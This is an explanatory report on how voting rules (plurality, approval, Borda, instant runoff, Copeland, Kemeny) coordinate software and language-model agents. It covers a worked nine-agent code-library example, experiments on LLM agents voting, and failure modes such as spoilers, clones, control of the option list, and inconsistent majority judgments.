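# Voting and other social choice mechanisms for coordinating artificial agents, and how they fail

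## Why software agents vote, and the terms needed

A voting rule is a procedure that turns the preferences of several parties into one decision. Social choice theory, the study of such procedures, developed around elections and committees, but its results apply to any group whose members rank the same options differently, which now includes groups of software agents. In this report, an agent is a program that pursues a goal without step-by-step human direction, such as a robot's controller, a trading program, or a large language model with access to tools. Agents that share a machine, a budget or a codebase often have to act jointly, so they need a way to choose one course of action.

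Suppose nine companies maintain a common software library, and each has built a coding agent with the right to edit it. The library's login code has a fault. Together, the agents can patch the present code (plan A), reorganise it and remove the duplicated parts (plan B), or replace it with a new module (plan C). They cannot mix the plans, because a library with half a patch and half a replacement would not work. Each agent works only for its own company. One company has a product launch next week, and another will have to maintain the code for years. Here, "an agent prefers A to B" means only that its program or its owner's instructions rank A above B.

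*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which proposes a protocol for agents with different owners, describes a smaller version of this case. Two engineers' agents edit the same login files at the same time, one to fix a bug and the other to remove duplication. Their edits cause a merge conflict, one agent overwrites the other's work, or the merged code looks plausible but is inconsistent. The same problem arises when relatives' agents plan a holiday together or rival teams' agents share a computing cluster.

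### Controller, negotiation, market or vote

The simplest remedy is to let one program decide. A central controller, or orchestrator, splits a request into parts, hands them to worker agents, watches their progress and decides when to stop. *InconLens* (2026) counts this design among the most widely used for language-model agents. It makes good sense inside one company, but among nine companies it raises a problem of authority. Qian and colleagues call the person or organisation to which an agent answers its "principal". A single principal can end any dispute by giving an order, but nine independent principals have no common superior, and if each appoints its own orchestrator, the disputes remain. A controller also needs to know a great deal. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) objects that global planners assume full information and ignore what each agent privately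 spends to do its work. The companies could solve the problem of authority by appointing a neutral arbiter, but the arbiter would still need this information.

Negotiation needs no superior. The agents exchange proposals until all of them accept one, and they may invent a plan D that nobody had listed, or trade a concession now for a favour later. But they may never reach agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 language-model agents about the easiest task of this kind. The agents had to settle on one of their starting numbers, all between 0 and 50, and no agent had any stake in which number won. They exchanged proposals and reasons for up to 50 rounds, and a run ended early if two thirds of them voted to stop. Of 600 runs without a saboteur, 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The rate was 46.6% in groups of four and 33.3% in groups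 of sixteen, and failed runs typically stalled until time ran out. The models were small, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the larger one succeeded far more often (67.4% against 15.8%), so a frontier model would presumably do better at this task.

Stronger models have also failed to agree when bargaining with something at stake. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), which tested GPT-5.2, Gemini and DeepSeek models among others, simulated negotiations among several parties ended without agreement in all 135 runs that relied on the models' built-in reasoning. With a structured ledger added and the protocol unchanged, 141 of 180 runs ended in a deal. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly found that prompted agents playing the number game missed an agreement that classical theory shows to be achievable. A fixed filter from that theory, wrapped around the agents, restored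 agreement when every agent could message every other. So the models could agree, but they needed more structure than free discussion gave them. A deal may also reflect little of what the parties want. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that language-model negotiators understood the other side's preferences well when told them, yet the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers.

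An older argument for doing without negotiation applies however well the agents bargain. The computer scientists Ephrati and Rosenschein observed in 1991 that anyone who knows the agents' preferences and has a standard for a good outcome can compute the best option. Negotiation is therefore useful mainly for revealing preferences, and is less necessary if another method can reveal them. Their argument requires that preferences stay fixed while the agents talk. If an agent learns something from another's argument and changes its ranking, talking has achieved something that voting alone can't. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025) objects that voting rules and auctions both assume static preferences and shared objectives. The objection about shared objectives seems mistaken for voting, whose theory starts from conflicting preferences. The objection about static preferences is fair, though a group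 can talk first and vote afterwards.

Markets coordinate agents through prices. Under the Contract Net Protocol, which dates from 1978, a manager announces a task, other agents bid for it with estimates of their costs, and the manager picks a bid. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents it, alongside voting, as a way to coordinate language-model agents. Markets suit decisions about who does what. Conitzer explains in *Making Decisions Based on the Preferences of Multiple Agents* that a designer can usually assume in such cases that an agent wants fewer chores and more resources, and doesn't mind how the rest is divided among the others. A designer can't assume this about a joint plan, because all nine companies have to live with the result and may rank the plans in any order. Peter Stone notes in his lecture slides that the result of an auction affects the buyer and seller,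 while the result of a vote affects everyone. Markets also require a currency, and *MarketBench* (2026) stresses that a meaningful bid depends on an agent's ability to judge its own costs and chance of success.

A vote requires only an order of preference from each agent. Nine agents can decide with nine ballots and one count, whereas nine agents that all write to one another send 72 messages in every round. The count always ends, and each owner can repeat it from the ballots without trusting anybody's judgement. *Fair Agents* (2026) recommends social choice over free-form negotiation partly for this transparency. It also cites a comparison by Uchoa and colleagues in which mediation by a language model could favour marginalised groups, while aggregation by rule tended to raise overall utility, so minorities may fare worse under the more transparent method.

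Before the agents can vote, somebody has to list the options and the eligible voters and choose a rule. The group also needs some assurance that the losers will help carry out the winning plan, and it has to divide the work. Every agent must evaluate the options before the count, which takes significant computation for language models. *EMS* (2026) criticizes ordinary majority voting for running every agent even when the first few votes have already decided the result. Rankings also don't record how strongly voters feel, so a company that plan C would ruin may submit the same ballot as one that finds C slightly inconvenient.

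The result of a vote depends on the rule as well as the ballots. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) examined systems that make one recommendation to two people, and showed that the same ratings support different recommendations under different established procedures. If nobody has specified a procedure, whoever runs the vote influences the outcome by choosing one. In *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems*, Ephrati and Rosenschein (1996) describe a setting in which the designers of a shared environment fix the rules before each builder designs an agent with those rules in mind. A rule for software agents must therefore work even when the agents' builders have studied it.

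### Ballots, profiles and rules

An option is one of the courses of action the group must choose among, here the joint plans A, B and C. A preference ranking orders the options from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives the formal conditions: for any two options, one ranks above the other; no option ranks above itself; and an agent that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Three options allow six such rankings.

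A ballot is what an agent reports to the mechanism. It is usually a ranking, though some rules use a single name, a set of acceptable options or a grade for each option. A ballot may differ from the agent's true ranking, and the other agents generally have no way to check. A profile is the list of all the agents' ballots. In the library case the profile looks like this:

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
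|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

Four companies want as little disruption as possible. Three want a fresh start and like the patch least. Two prefer the reorganisation, then the new module, then the patch. We assume for now that all nine ballots are honest. Brandt, Conitzer and Endriss (2012), in *Computational Social Choice*, use the same pattern of preferences in an example where four Dutchmen, three Germans and two Frenchmen must choose one drink to share at lunch, with milk as A, wine as B and beer as C.

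A voting rule is a function that returns one option for every possible profile. Nine agents with six possible rankings each can produce 6⁹ = 10,077,696 profiles. If the rule depends only on how many agents chose each ranking, and not on which agents chose it, 2,002 distinct cases remain.

Some of those cases produce ties. Suppose two agents vote on two options and each option gets one vote. A rule that must return a single winner then has to treat either the agents or the options unequally, as Brandt and colleagues point out, unless it chooses at random. Designers can break ties by tossing a coin, applying a second rule, or fixing an order in advance. The nine agents use a fixed order that ranks C first, then B, then A. This gives C a slight advantage, but anyone who repeats the count gets the same result.

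A pairwise majority vote compares two options and ignores the rest. One option beats another if more agents rank it above the other than below it. If four agents rank A above B and five rank B above A, B beats A by five to four. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who studied such contests in the 1780s. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner, and none can have more than one, because two winners would each have to beat the other.

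A voting rule returns only one option, but other procedures return a ranking of all of them. A full ranking helps when the first choice may fall through and the group would need a replacement at once, or when the order itself is the desired result, as in merging results from several search engines. Conitzer reports that Duke University's computer science department once merged its admissions committee members' separate rankings of more than a hundred doctoral applicants into one. The nine agents will carry out one plan, so they need only a winner. A ranking would also require them to agree on a consistent order among plans they will never carry out.

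### Conflicts of interest and questions of fact

The nine companies disagree because they want different things. If all nine instead wanted the plan that leaves the fewest security holes, their agents could disagree only about which plan that is. The table of ballots could be the same, but one plan would be correct regardless of what the agents thought. *Computational Social Choice* (Endriss, 2014), a lecture for students of autonomous agents, lists both uses of social choice in multi-agent systems, coordinating the agents' actions and aggregating their beliefs. Philosophers make the same distinction between procedural views of voting, which concern whether the group decided fairly, and epistemic views, which concern whether it decided correctly.

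When agents' interests conflict, no outside fact can show that the group chose wrongly, so objections concern the procedure: it overrode a majority, gave one agent all the power, or rewarded a dishonest ballot. Agents in this situation have a reason to lie, because each is trying to get its own plan through. Agents that share a goal have much less reason to lie, and the danger is that most of them are honestly mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives two conditions for trusting a majority on a question with two possible answers: each voter must be right more than half the time, and the voters' errors must be independent. Under those conditions, a larger group is more likely to be right, but if each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. Safeguards against lying don't correct errors the agents share, and a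 more accurate agent may still lie for its owner.

Real votes often mix the two. The company with a launch next week may believe that the patch is also the safest plan, and its ballot does not show which consideration decided the ranking.

### From negotiation to routine voting

Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda argued over voting rules in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the subject its modern mathematical form in 1951. In the 1980s, researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, the study of programs that solve problems together, still mostly handled disagreement through negotiation, though a few tried markets. Ephrati and Rosenschein proposed voting instead in 1991, with a tax to make honest reporting in each agent's interest.

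At about the same time, John Bartholdi, James Orlin, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick published papers on how much computation it takes to find the winner of an election, or to find a false vote that gets the voter a better outcome. Brandt and colleagues regard these papers as the first clear examples of computational social choice, the field that joins voting theory to computer science. Only scattered work followed in the 1990s. Interest then rose quickly as researchers saw the field's relevance to multi-agent systems and electronic commerce, and the first workshop named after the field took place in 2006.

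Developers of language-model systems drew on little of this theory when they adopted voting. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) surveyed 52 systems in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* and found that most let one agent decide or simply counted first choices. Such counts are now routine. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes majority votes at the end of debates, votes within nested groups that then send representatives to a higher-level group, and votes weighted by each agent's stated confidence. In *AppCopilot* (2025), which operates a mobile phone, several agents propose the next action. The system takes the most common proposal when the action is a key press, and the geometric centre of the proposals when it is a point on the screen. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*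 (2026) keeps the underlying model constant to compare decision procedures. In most of these systems, one owner runs all the agents, and they vote to get an answer right. Votes between agents of rival owners, like the nine companies' agents, still exist mainly in theory and in proposals.

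## How voting rules turn ballots into one joint action

The common voting rules differ mainly in how much of each agent's ranking they use. Some count only first choices, while others count every position or every pairwise comparison. Because of this difference, each of the three plans in the nine-agent example wins under some rule, even though the agents' preferences stay the same.

Most of the counts below follow from three pairwise votes. B (the reorganisation) and C (the new module) each beat A (the patch) by 5 to 4, and B beats C by 6 to 3, so B is the Condorcet winner. In the formulas, m is the number of options and N(x, y) is the number of agents that rank x above y, so N(B, A) = 5.

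### Rules that add up points

Under plurality, each agent names one option, and an option's score is the number of ballots that name it. A gets 4 votes, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so the group applies the patch (A), which five of the nine companies like least.

An approval ballot lists any number of acceptable options, and an option's score is the number of ballots that include it. An agent's ranking doesn't determine its ballot, because the agent must also decide how far down the ranking to approve. If every agent approves its top two plans, B wins with 9 approvals to C's 5 and A's 4. If every agent approves only its favourite, A wins, as under plurality. If the four A supporters approve only A and the other five agents approve both B and C, then B and C tie at 5 and the fixed order gives the win to C. All these ballots are honest, in that no agent approves a plan while leaving out one it prefers.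 Brandt and colleagues don't count approval as a voting rule in the strict sense, because such a rule takes rankings as input. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) specify a test for language models as voters and set the cutoff by convention, so that an honest agent approves the top half of its ranking, rounded up.

Borda's rule uses the whole ranking. An option gets m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to 0 for last. With three plans, A gets 4 × 2 = 8 points, B gets 2 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 11, and C gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. B wins because no agent ranks it last. The score of x also equals the sum of N(x, y) over all other options y, which is the total number of votes x receives in its pairwise contests.

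Plurality and Borda's rule are both scoring rules, which assign a fixed number of points to each position on a ballot. Suppose a first place is worth 1 point, a second place s, and a last place 0. Then A scores 4, B scores 2 + 7s and C scores 3 + 2s. B ties with A when s is 2/7, and the fixed tie-breaking order then favours B. The rule therefore selects the patch (A) if the designer sets s at 0.25, but the reorganisation (B) if s is 0.3.

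If a scoring rule gives 1 point for first place, s for second and 0 for third, no value of s makes it elect the Condorcet winner in every profile. Brandt and colleagues give an example by Peter Fishburn with 17 voters and options X, Y and Z. Six voters rank them X, Y, Z; three rank them Z, X, Y; four rank them Y, X, Z; and four rank them Y, Z, X. X is the Condorcet winner because it beats Y by 9 to 8 and Z by 10 to 7. But X scores 6 + 7s and Y scores 8 + 6s, so Y is ahead for every s between 0 and 1. Borda's rule is the only scoring rule that never gives a Condorcet winner the lowest score.

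### Rules that eliminate options or compare them in pairs

Instant runoff takes a ranking from each agent. Each round counts every ballot for its highest-ranked remaining option, then removes the option with the fewest votes, until one is left. If two options tie for removal, the one lower in the fixed order goes. In the first round B has only two votes and drops out. Both of its ballots rank C second, so C beats A by 5 to 4. The group writes a new module, although six of the nine agents would rather reorganise the old code. B would have beaten either rival head to head, but it was removed before its seven second places on the other agents' ballots could count.

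Copeland's rule uses the same rankings to compare every pair of options by majority vote. An option's score is the number of options it beats, plus half the number it ties with. B scores 2, C scores 1 and A scores 0. A Condorcet winner scores m − 1 and every other option scores less, so a Condorcet winner always wins. The rule ignores margins, so a 5–4 victory counts as much as a unanimous one. When there are few options, few different scores are possible, so ties are common and the fixed order decides more often than under Borda's rule.

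Kemeny's rule finds the ranking of all the options that has the least total disagreement with the ballots, and its top option wins. The disagreement between two rankings, known as the Kendall tau distance, is the number of pairs they put in opposite order. A ranking's total distance from the ballots is the sum of N(y, x) over every pair in which it places x above y. For the order B, C, A, the total is 3 + 4 + 4 = 11. The order B, A, C has a total of 12, and the other four orders have totals between 13 and 16, so B wins. A Condorcet winner always comes first in a Kemeny ranking, because if another option were directly above it, swapping the two would reduce the total distance without changing the order of any other pair.

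| Rule | A (patch) | B (reorganise) | C (new module) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, votes | 4 | 2 | 3 | A |
| Approval of top two, approvals | 4 | 9 | 5 | B |
| Borda, points | 8 | 11 | 8 | B |
| Instant runoff, votes by round | 4, then 4 | 2, then out | 3, then 5 | C |
| Copeland, contests won | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Kemeny, lowest cost with this plan on top | 13 | 11 | 14 | B |

The patch is hard to defend on these ballots, since a majority would prefer either alternative. The choice between B and C is more debatable. A majority prefers B in every comparison, but only two companies rank it first, and the ballots don't record how strongly the other seven prefer their favourites. The example shows that first choices alone are not enough to identify B, so a group that wants the Condorcet winner has to collect more information from its agents.

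### What ballots and counts cost

Ballots take little data to send. With m options there are m possible plurality ballots, 2<sup>m</sup> approval sets and m! rankings. For ten options that makes 10, 1,024 and 3,628,800, and three bytes are enough to encode any of them. Working out the ballot takes more effort. An agent can find the best of ten plans with nine pairwise comparisons, but putting all ten in order can take 22 or more. If each comparison means running a language model over two long proposals, a full ranking may take more than twice as much computation as choosing a single favorite.

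Most voting rules also take little computation to count. With m options, plurality, approval and Borda's rule need one pass through the ballots, and instant runoff needs at most m − 1 rounds. Copeland's rule needs m(m − 1)/2 pairwise votes, which is 45 for ten options. Kemeny's rule is the exception, since a brute-force search must check 6 rankings for three options, about 3.6 million for ten, and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty.

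Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed in 1989 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that the problem stays hard with only four voters, but left the case of three open. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) settled that case with a proof that OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found in about four hours, building on its earlier proof for five voters. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) proved the same result independently. With two voters the problem is easy, because either voter's own ranking is optimal. Adding two exactly opposite ballots changes no majority margin, so the hardness for three voters extends to five, seven and nine.

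Majority cycles make the Kemeny ranking hard to compute. If the pairwise majorities form a consistent order, that order is the Kemeny ranking. If they form cycles, the count has to find the set of majorities with the smallest total margin that can be overruled to leave a consistent order, and the possible combinations multiply as options are added. Madarasi showed that the count is fast when more than two thirds of the voters agree on each pair, because no cycle can then arise, but that hard cases exist when the guaranteed agreement is two thirds or less.

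This difficulty doesn't matter for nine agents and three plans, because anyone can check all six rankings by hand. It would matter if the agents had to put fifty repair tasks in order, and owners could then no longer easily repeat the count, which is one advantage of voting. An owner can quickly compute how much an announced ranking disagrees with the ballots, but Madarasi proved that confirming that no other ranking disagrees less is also intractable in general, even with three ballots. Approximate methods can find a ranking with close to the least disagreement, but it may put a different task first than the best ranking would.

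### Missing and invalid ballots

Software agents can crash, time out or return text that no program can interpret as a ballot. If the ballot of one of A's four supporters is lost, A and C tie under plurality at three votes each, and C wins by the fixed tie-breaking order. Instant runoff, Borda's rule and Copeland's rule would each pick the same winner as before, whichever single ballot was lost. These three rules are not always this robust, but the example shows that a group needs a policy on missing ballots before it votes.

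Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues specify what makes a ballot valid. A ranking must contain every option exactly once and nothing else, separated by commas, line breaks or other marks. An empty approval set is valid, but a reply with contradictory final ballots is not. When a ballot is invalid, their test keeps the outcome that an honest ballot would have produced, which is possible because the experimenters know the voter's true ranking. The operator of a real vote doesn't know it. The operator could discard the ballot, substitute a default or ask the agent again, but an agent that votes again may already have seen the other ballots.

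The effect of an abstention depends on the voting threshold. In *RoundTable* (Cho, Shu et al., 2024), an early comparison of voting rules among language-model agents, agents could decline to vote. The majority rule required more than half of all agents, so an abstention had the same effect as a vote against every proposal. If no proposal passed, the previous decision stood. A rule requiring more than half of the ballots cast would have let the agents who voted decide. In the same experiments, models made fewer formatting errors when naming one proposal than when rating or ranking them all. A more informative ballot may therefore lose some of its advantage through spoiled votes, at least with weak models.

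### What changes when language-model agents vote

The counts above treat the ballots as fixed. Language-model agents usually know the voting rule while they discuss, write proposals and vote, so changing the rule may change the ballots too.

Cho and colleagues tested this with three agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In their main task, the agents had to divide 100 units of each of three goods, and each agent mostly wanted a different good. In each of ten rounds, every agent sent a message, could propose a division, and voted on the latest proposals and the standing decision. They ran the task 100 times under each of six rules: unanimity, majority, plurality, ratings from 1 to 5, ranked voting, and cumulative voting, in which each agent distributes a fixed number of points. They measured the agents' total utility as a share of the highest possible total.

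After three rounds, groups under unanimity had reached 34% of the maximum, against 79% to 81% under the other five rules. After ten rounds, unanimity had reached 48% and the others 77% to 80%. But unanimity produced the most equal divisions, with the worst-off agent getting 88% as much utility as the best-off, compared with 58% to 67% under the other rules. The other five rules differed mostly in speed. Over the first three rounds, ranked voting averaged 77% and plurality 64%. The model mattered more than the choice among these five rules. Under majority voting, GPT-3.5 Turbo ended at 64% and Llama 3.1 70B at 97%.

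The cause of these differences is uncertain for two reasons. Agents knew which rule applied and held separate conversations under each one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of how votes were counted from the rule's effect on what agents proposed. The rules also treated deadlock differently. Each run began with no decision, and a tie under plurality changed nothing. Three agents that each vote for their own proposal always tie, whereas rating or ranking the same proposals will often produce a winner. Ranked voting may therefore have been faster because it resolved more ties, and unanimity's low scores probably reflect many runs in which nothing had yet passed.

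In *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose one reply to a struggling student. One agent broke the task into steps, one corrected misconceptions, one encouraged the student, and one prompted the student to reflect. Each drafted a reply, criticised all four drafts without seeing who wrote them, and revised its own. The agents then voted by plurality, Borda's rule, approval or cumulative voting with 25 points per agent. If a tie persisted, the role ranked highest in a fixed order won, and Qiu and Gill recorded how often this fallback was needed. A smaller Claude model played the student, with six different personalities. Across 40 science and programming tasks, there were 240 interactions under each rule and 240 with a single general tutor as the baseline, for a total of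 1,200.

The voting rule clearly affected which agent won. The reflection agent won 113 of 236 turns under cumulative voting but only 43 of 223 under Borda's rule. The tie-breaking order decided 14% of final votes under approval, 10% under plurality, 5% under Borda's rule and 3% under cumulative voting. It is much less clear whether any rule produced better teaching. On science questions, students' scores rose most under approval, by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fell by 0.04 with the single tutor. On programming tasks, approval had the smallest gain in working code, 22 percentage points, compared with 30 for Borda's rule and 29 for the single tutor. Each condition had only about 60 science and 38 programming interactions, so Qiu and Gill treat these outcomes as descriptive only.

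They also held a trial vote before the revisions, and its leader lost the final vote in 56% to 70% of turns. They attribute this to deliberation, but some of the reversals may be noise. Two independent random picks from four proposals would differ 75% of the time, and the experiment had no control in which agents voted twice on unchanged drafts. The single tutor received no criticism and made no revisions, so comparing against it can't isolate the benefit of voting. They also instructed each agent to vote as an impartial assessor, which makes the experiment a weaker test of conflicting interests than the agents' roles suggest.

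The two experiments use different rules under the name "ranked voting". Qiu and Gill gave 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, which is Borda's rule. Cho and colleagues gave 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. On the nine agents' ballots, those fractions give A 5.67 points, B 5.5 and C 5.33, so the patch wins, whereas the reorganisation wins under Borda's rule. A developer who adopts "ranked voting" because of either experiment needs to check how many points that experiment gave for each place.

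In both experiments the winning proposal took effect automatically. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) studied a vote that the agents could ignore. In their simulation, AgentElect, eight or twenty agents harvest a shared stock that regrows each cycle, and the run ends early if they deplete it. Four candidates with personalities from altruistic to competitive each write a harvesting policy, and the remaining agents elect one candidate by plurality. The winner's policy guides the group, but every agent chooses its own harvest in private. The baselines were groups without a leader and groups with one permanent leader of a given personality. They ran 640 simulations of up to six cycles with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

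Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer. They also harvested 16.7% more than groups with permanent leaders, but the average for permanent leaders includes groups under competitive leaders, which usually collapsed after one cycle. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful, the total harvest averaged 179 under elected leaders, 101 under a permanent competitive leader, and 221 under a permanent prosocial leader, who sought to maximise the group's reward. The elections mainly protected groups from a bad leader, and groups with a permanent prosocial leader did better than those that held elections. Elections also didn't make the candidates follow a common policy. When one candidate of each type stood, the competitive one took 11.5 units per cycle and the prosocial one took 4.7.

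The groups with elections differed from the leaderless groups in several ways at once. The leaderless groups contained only neutral agents, while the groups with elections had four agents with strong personalities, written policies, and a leader who reported on each harvest. A fairer baseline would keep the same four candidates and pick the leader by lot. Faulkner and colleagues used only plurality voting, so their results can inform the choice of whether to hold an election, but not which voting rule to use.

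## Who writes the options, and votes on plans with several parts

The nine agents can vote only for plans on the list, so whoever writes the list can influence the result. When all three plans are listed, the patch (A) wins under plurality with four votes, because the other five agents split their votes between the new module (C) and the reorganisation (B). If B is left out, its two supporters vote for C, which then beats A by 5 to 4. If C is left out instead, B beats A by 5 to 4. An organiser who knows the agents' preferences can therefore get any of the three plans by choosing which ones to list.

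Computer scientists call this control by adding or deleting options. No voting rule can choose a plan that isn't on the list, so no rule fully prevents it. Letting every agent submit options takes away the organiser's veto, but then the agents can use the list strategically. For example, the two agents that favour B could withdraw it to get C, their second choice, instead of A, their last. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, cite a proof that, under any rule that respects unanimous votes and doesn't let one voter decide everything, a candidate can sometimes do better by withdrawing.

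In many language-model systems, the voters also write the options. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, the agents discuss a problem, each writes a final answer, and the group votes on those answers. Agents that run the same model may well fill the list with answers that differ only in wording. If a separate planning program generates the options from the agents' stated goals, an agent can distort the list by misstating its goals.

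### Spoilers and clones

A spoiler is a losing option whose presence changes which of the other options wins. Berker and colleagues give the example of Oregon's 1934 election for governor. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes, although a Republican and a former Republican running as an independent together received 182,442.

Nicolaus Tideman once won a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend. In 1987 he defined similar candidates precisely, calling options clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. The definition depends only on the ballots, so clones may have little else in common. In the nine-agent example, B and C are clones because every agent ranks A either above both or below both. A voting rule is independent of clones if deleting one of a set of clones never changes whether an option from that set wins, or which option outside it wins.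 Plurality fails this test because deleting B makes its clone C win instead of A.

Clones can hurt or help the original option, depending on the voting rule. Under plurality, a copy takes votes from the original. C's supporters could submit a lightly edited version of A, and if A's four supporters split evenly between the two versions, C would win with three votes. Under Borda's rule, a copy can help the original. If C's supporters submit a slightly worse version of C, which every agent ranks immediately below C, then C gains a point on all nine ballots, but B gains one only on the six ballots that rank it above C. C, which had trailed B by 11 points to 8, now ties it at 17 and wins on the fixed tie-breaking order. A second inferior copy would put C ahead by 26 to 23.

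*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) confirms that neither plurality nor Borda's rule is independent of clones. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) compare nine voting methods, four of which resist clones: instant runoff, ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and maximal lotteries. Ranked pairs goes through the pairwise majorities from the largest margin to the smallest, accepting each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The option at the top of the resulting order wins, and for the nine agents that option is B. Maximal lotteries pick the winner at random, with probabilities calculated from the pairwise margins.

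A rule can be independent of clones and still choose the wrong clone. Instant runoff elects C from the full list, but B beats C by 6 to 3 if the organiser deletes A. This makes A a spoiler under instant runoff, even though it isn't a clone. A stricter condition, composition consistency, rules out this result. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) explains that it requires a rule to choose the best variant of the best project, whether the group votes in two stages or on all variants at once. In two stages, the nine agents would reject the patch and then choose B over C. Copeland's rule and all scoring rules also fail this condition in some profiles. Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which applies to all options, not only clones, is even harder to satisfy.

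Berker and colleagues found a way to add composition consistency to any rule that treats all options alike. Their algorithm groups the clones, runs the rule on the groups, and runs it again inside the winning group. The nine agents get B when the algorithm is applied to plurality. The modified rule can lose other guarantees the original had, such as that moving an option up on a ballot never makes it lose.

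These protections work only for exact clones. If one agent ranked A between B and C, then B and C would no longer be clones and the guarantees would not cover them. A language model that ranks twenty long drafts could easily place an unrelated draft between two near-duplicates by mistake. Developers can merge similar drafts before the vote, but then whoever decides which drafts are similar again controls the list.

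Near-duplicates also distort comparisons of AI systems. Lanctot and colleagues examined Elo, a chess rating system that developers also use to rank language models. In their example, one agent beats another 90% of the time. After they added copies of a third agent, to make ten in all, the ratings predicted that the first would beat the second only 63% of the time. Such ratings could mislead a team choosing an agent for a job just because one developer had submitted many versions of the same system.

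### Plans with too many combinations to rank

A joint plan often consists of several decisions. If reorganising the login code involves ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to support hardware keys or keep the old password format, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible plans. Ranking them all can take an agent nearly 8,800 pairwise comparisons, and each further choice doubles the number of plans. If each of the nine agents names only its favourite, they may name nine different plans, and the fixed order would then determine the winner. Voting on a shortlist reduces the work, but it gives power back to whoever writes the shortlist.

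In *Multi-Agent Planning as a Dynamic Search for Social Consensus* (1993), Ephrati and Rosenschein proposed that agents build a plan by voting on one joint action at a time. Each chosen action determines the state from which the next step begins. The agents don't have to list every plan or generate every possible end state in advance, and none has to reveal its full preferences. A variant also protects against untruthful votes.

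For ten yes-or-no choices, voting by steps could replace one vote among 1,024 plans with ten votes, each between two actions. Each vote may still require a lot of thought, because an agent that cares about the finished plan has to work out which plans each action leaves possible and which of those the others are likely to support later. Voting by steps therefore works best when agents can judge an early action by where it leads, and less well when a plan that everyone would like requires an action that looks unattractive at first.

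### Voting on each part separately

The agents could instead vote on every part separately but at the same time, and adopt the majority's choice for each. This needs only ten yes-or-no answers from each agent, but it can produce a plan that nobody wants.

Suppose three agents must decide which of three features to include in the next release: hardware keys, single sign-on (one login for several services) and login alerts. They have time to test only two. The agents' favourite plans are YYN, YNY and NYY, where Y means including a feature and N means leaving it out. Each feature gets two votes out of three, so the group adopts YYY. No agent asked for all three features, and if an untested release is worse than any other outcome, all three agents rank YYY last. Every agent voted honestly, but the ballots gave them no way to say that each feature was acceptable only if one of the others was left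 out.

Voting on each part separately can also fail when the parts don't interact. Suppose there is time to test everything, but each agent objects to a different feature more strongly than it supports the other two combined. All three agents would then prefer a release with none of the features to one with all of them. The majorities still produce YYY, because a yes-or-no vote doesn't record how much an agent cares about each part.

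Voting in a fixed order solves the testing problem. The agents vote on hardware keys, then single sign-on, then alerts, and learn each result before the next vote. If they vote on the first two features according to their favourite plans, both pass. There is then no time to test a third, so all three agents reject alerts and the group adopts YYN. If alerts come first and hardware keys last, the result is NYY. The order determines which feature the group leaves out, so whoever sets it has some of the power that an organiser has over the list. A fixed order also works badly when an early choice depends on a later one, because agents have to guess how the later vote will go.

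Voting on whole plans avoids unwanted combinations, because somebody proposed every plan on the ballot. In this example, though, each agent's favourite gets one vote, so the three plans tie. The agents would have to rank the plans to break the tie, and with more features they would again need a shortlist.

### When the group's answers contradict one another

The parts of a decision may also be connected by logic. Suppose three agents must launch an update if its tests have passed and a rollback (a way to restore the old version) is ready, and must not launch it otherwise. All three accept this policy, but they read the evidence differently:

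| | Tests passed? | Rollback ready? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority accepts both conditions for launching but rejects the launch, which is inconsistent even though each agent's own answers are consistent. Agents 1 and 2 accept the tests, and agents 1 and 3 accept the rollback, so each condition has a majority. Only agent 1 accepts both conditions, so the other two agents vote against launching.

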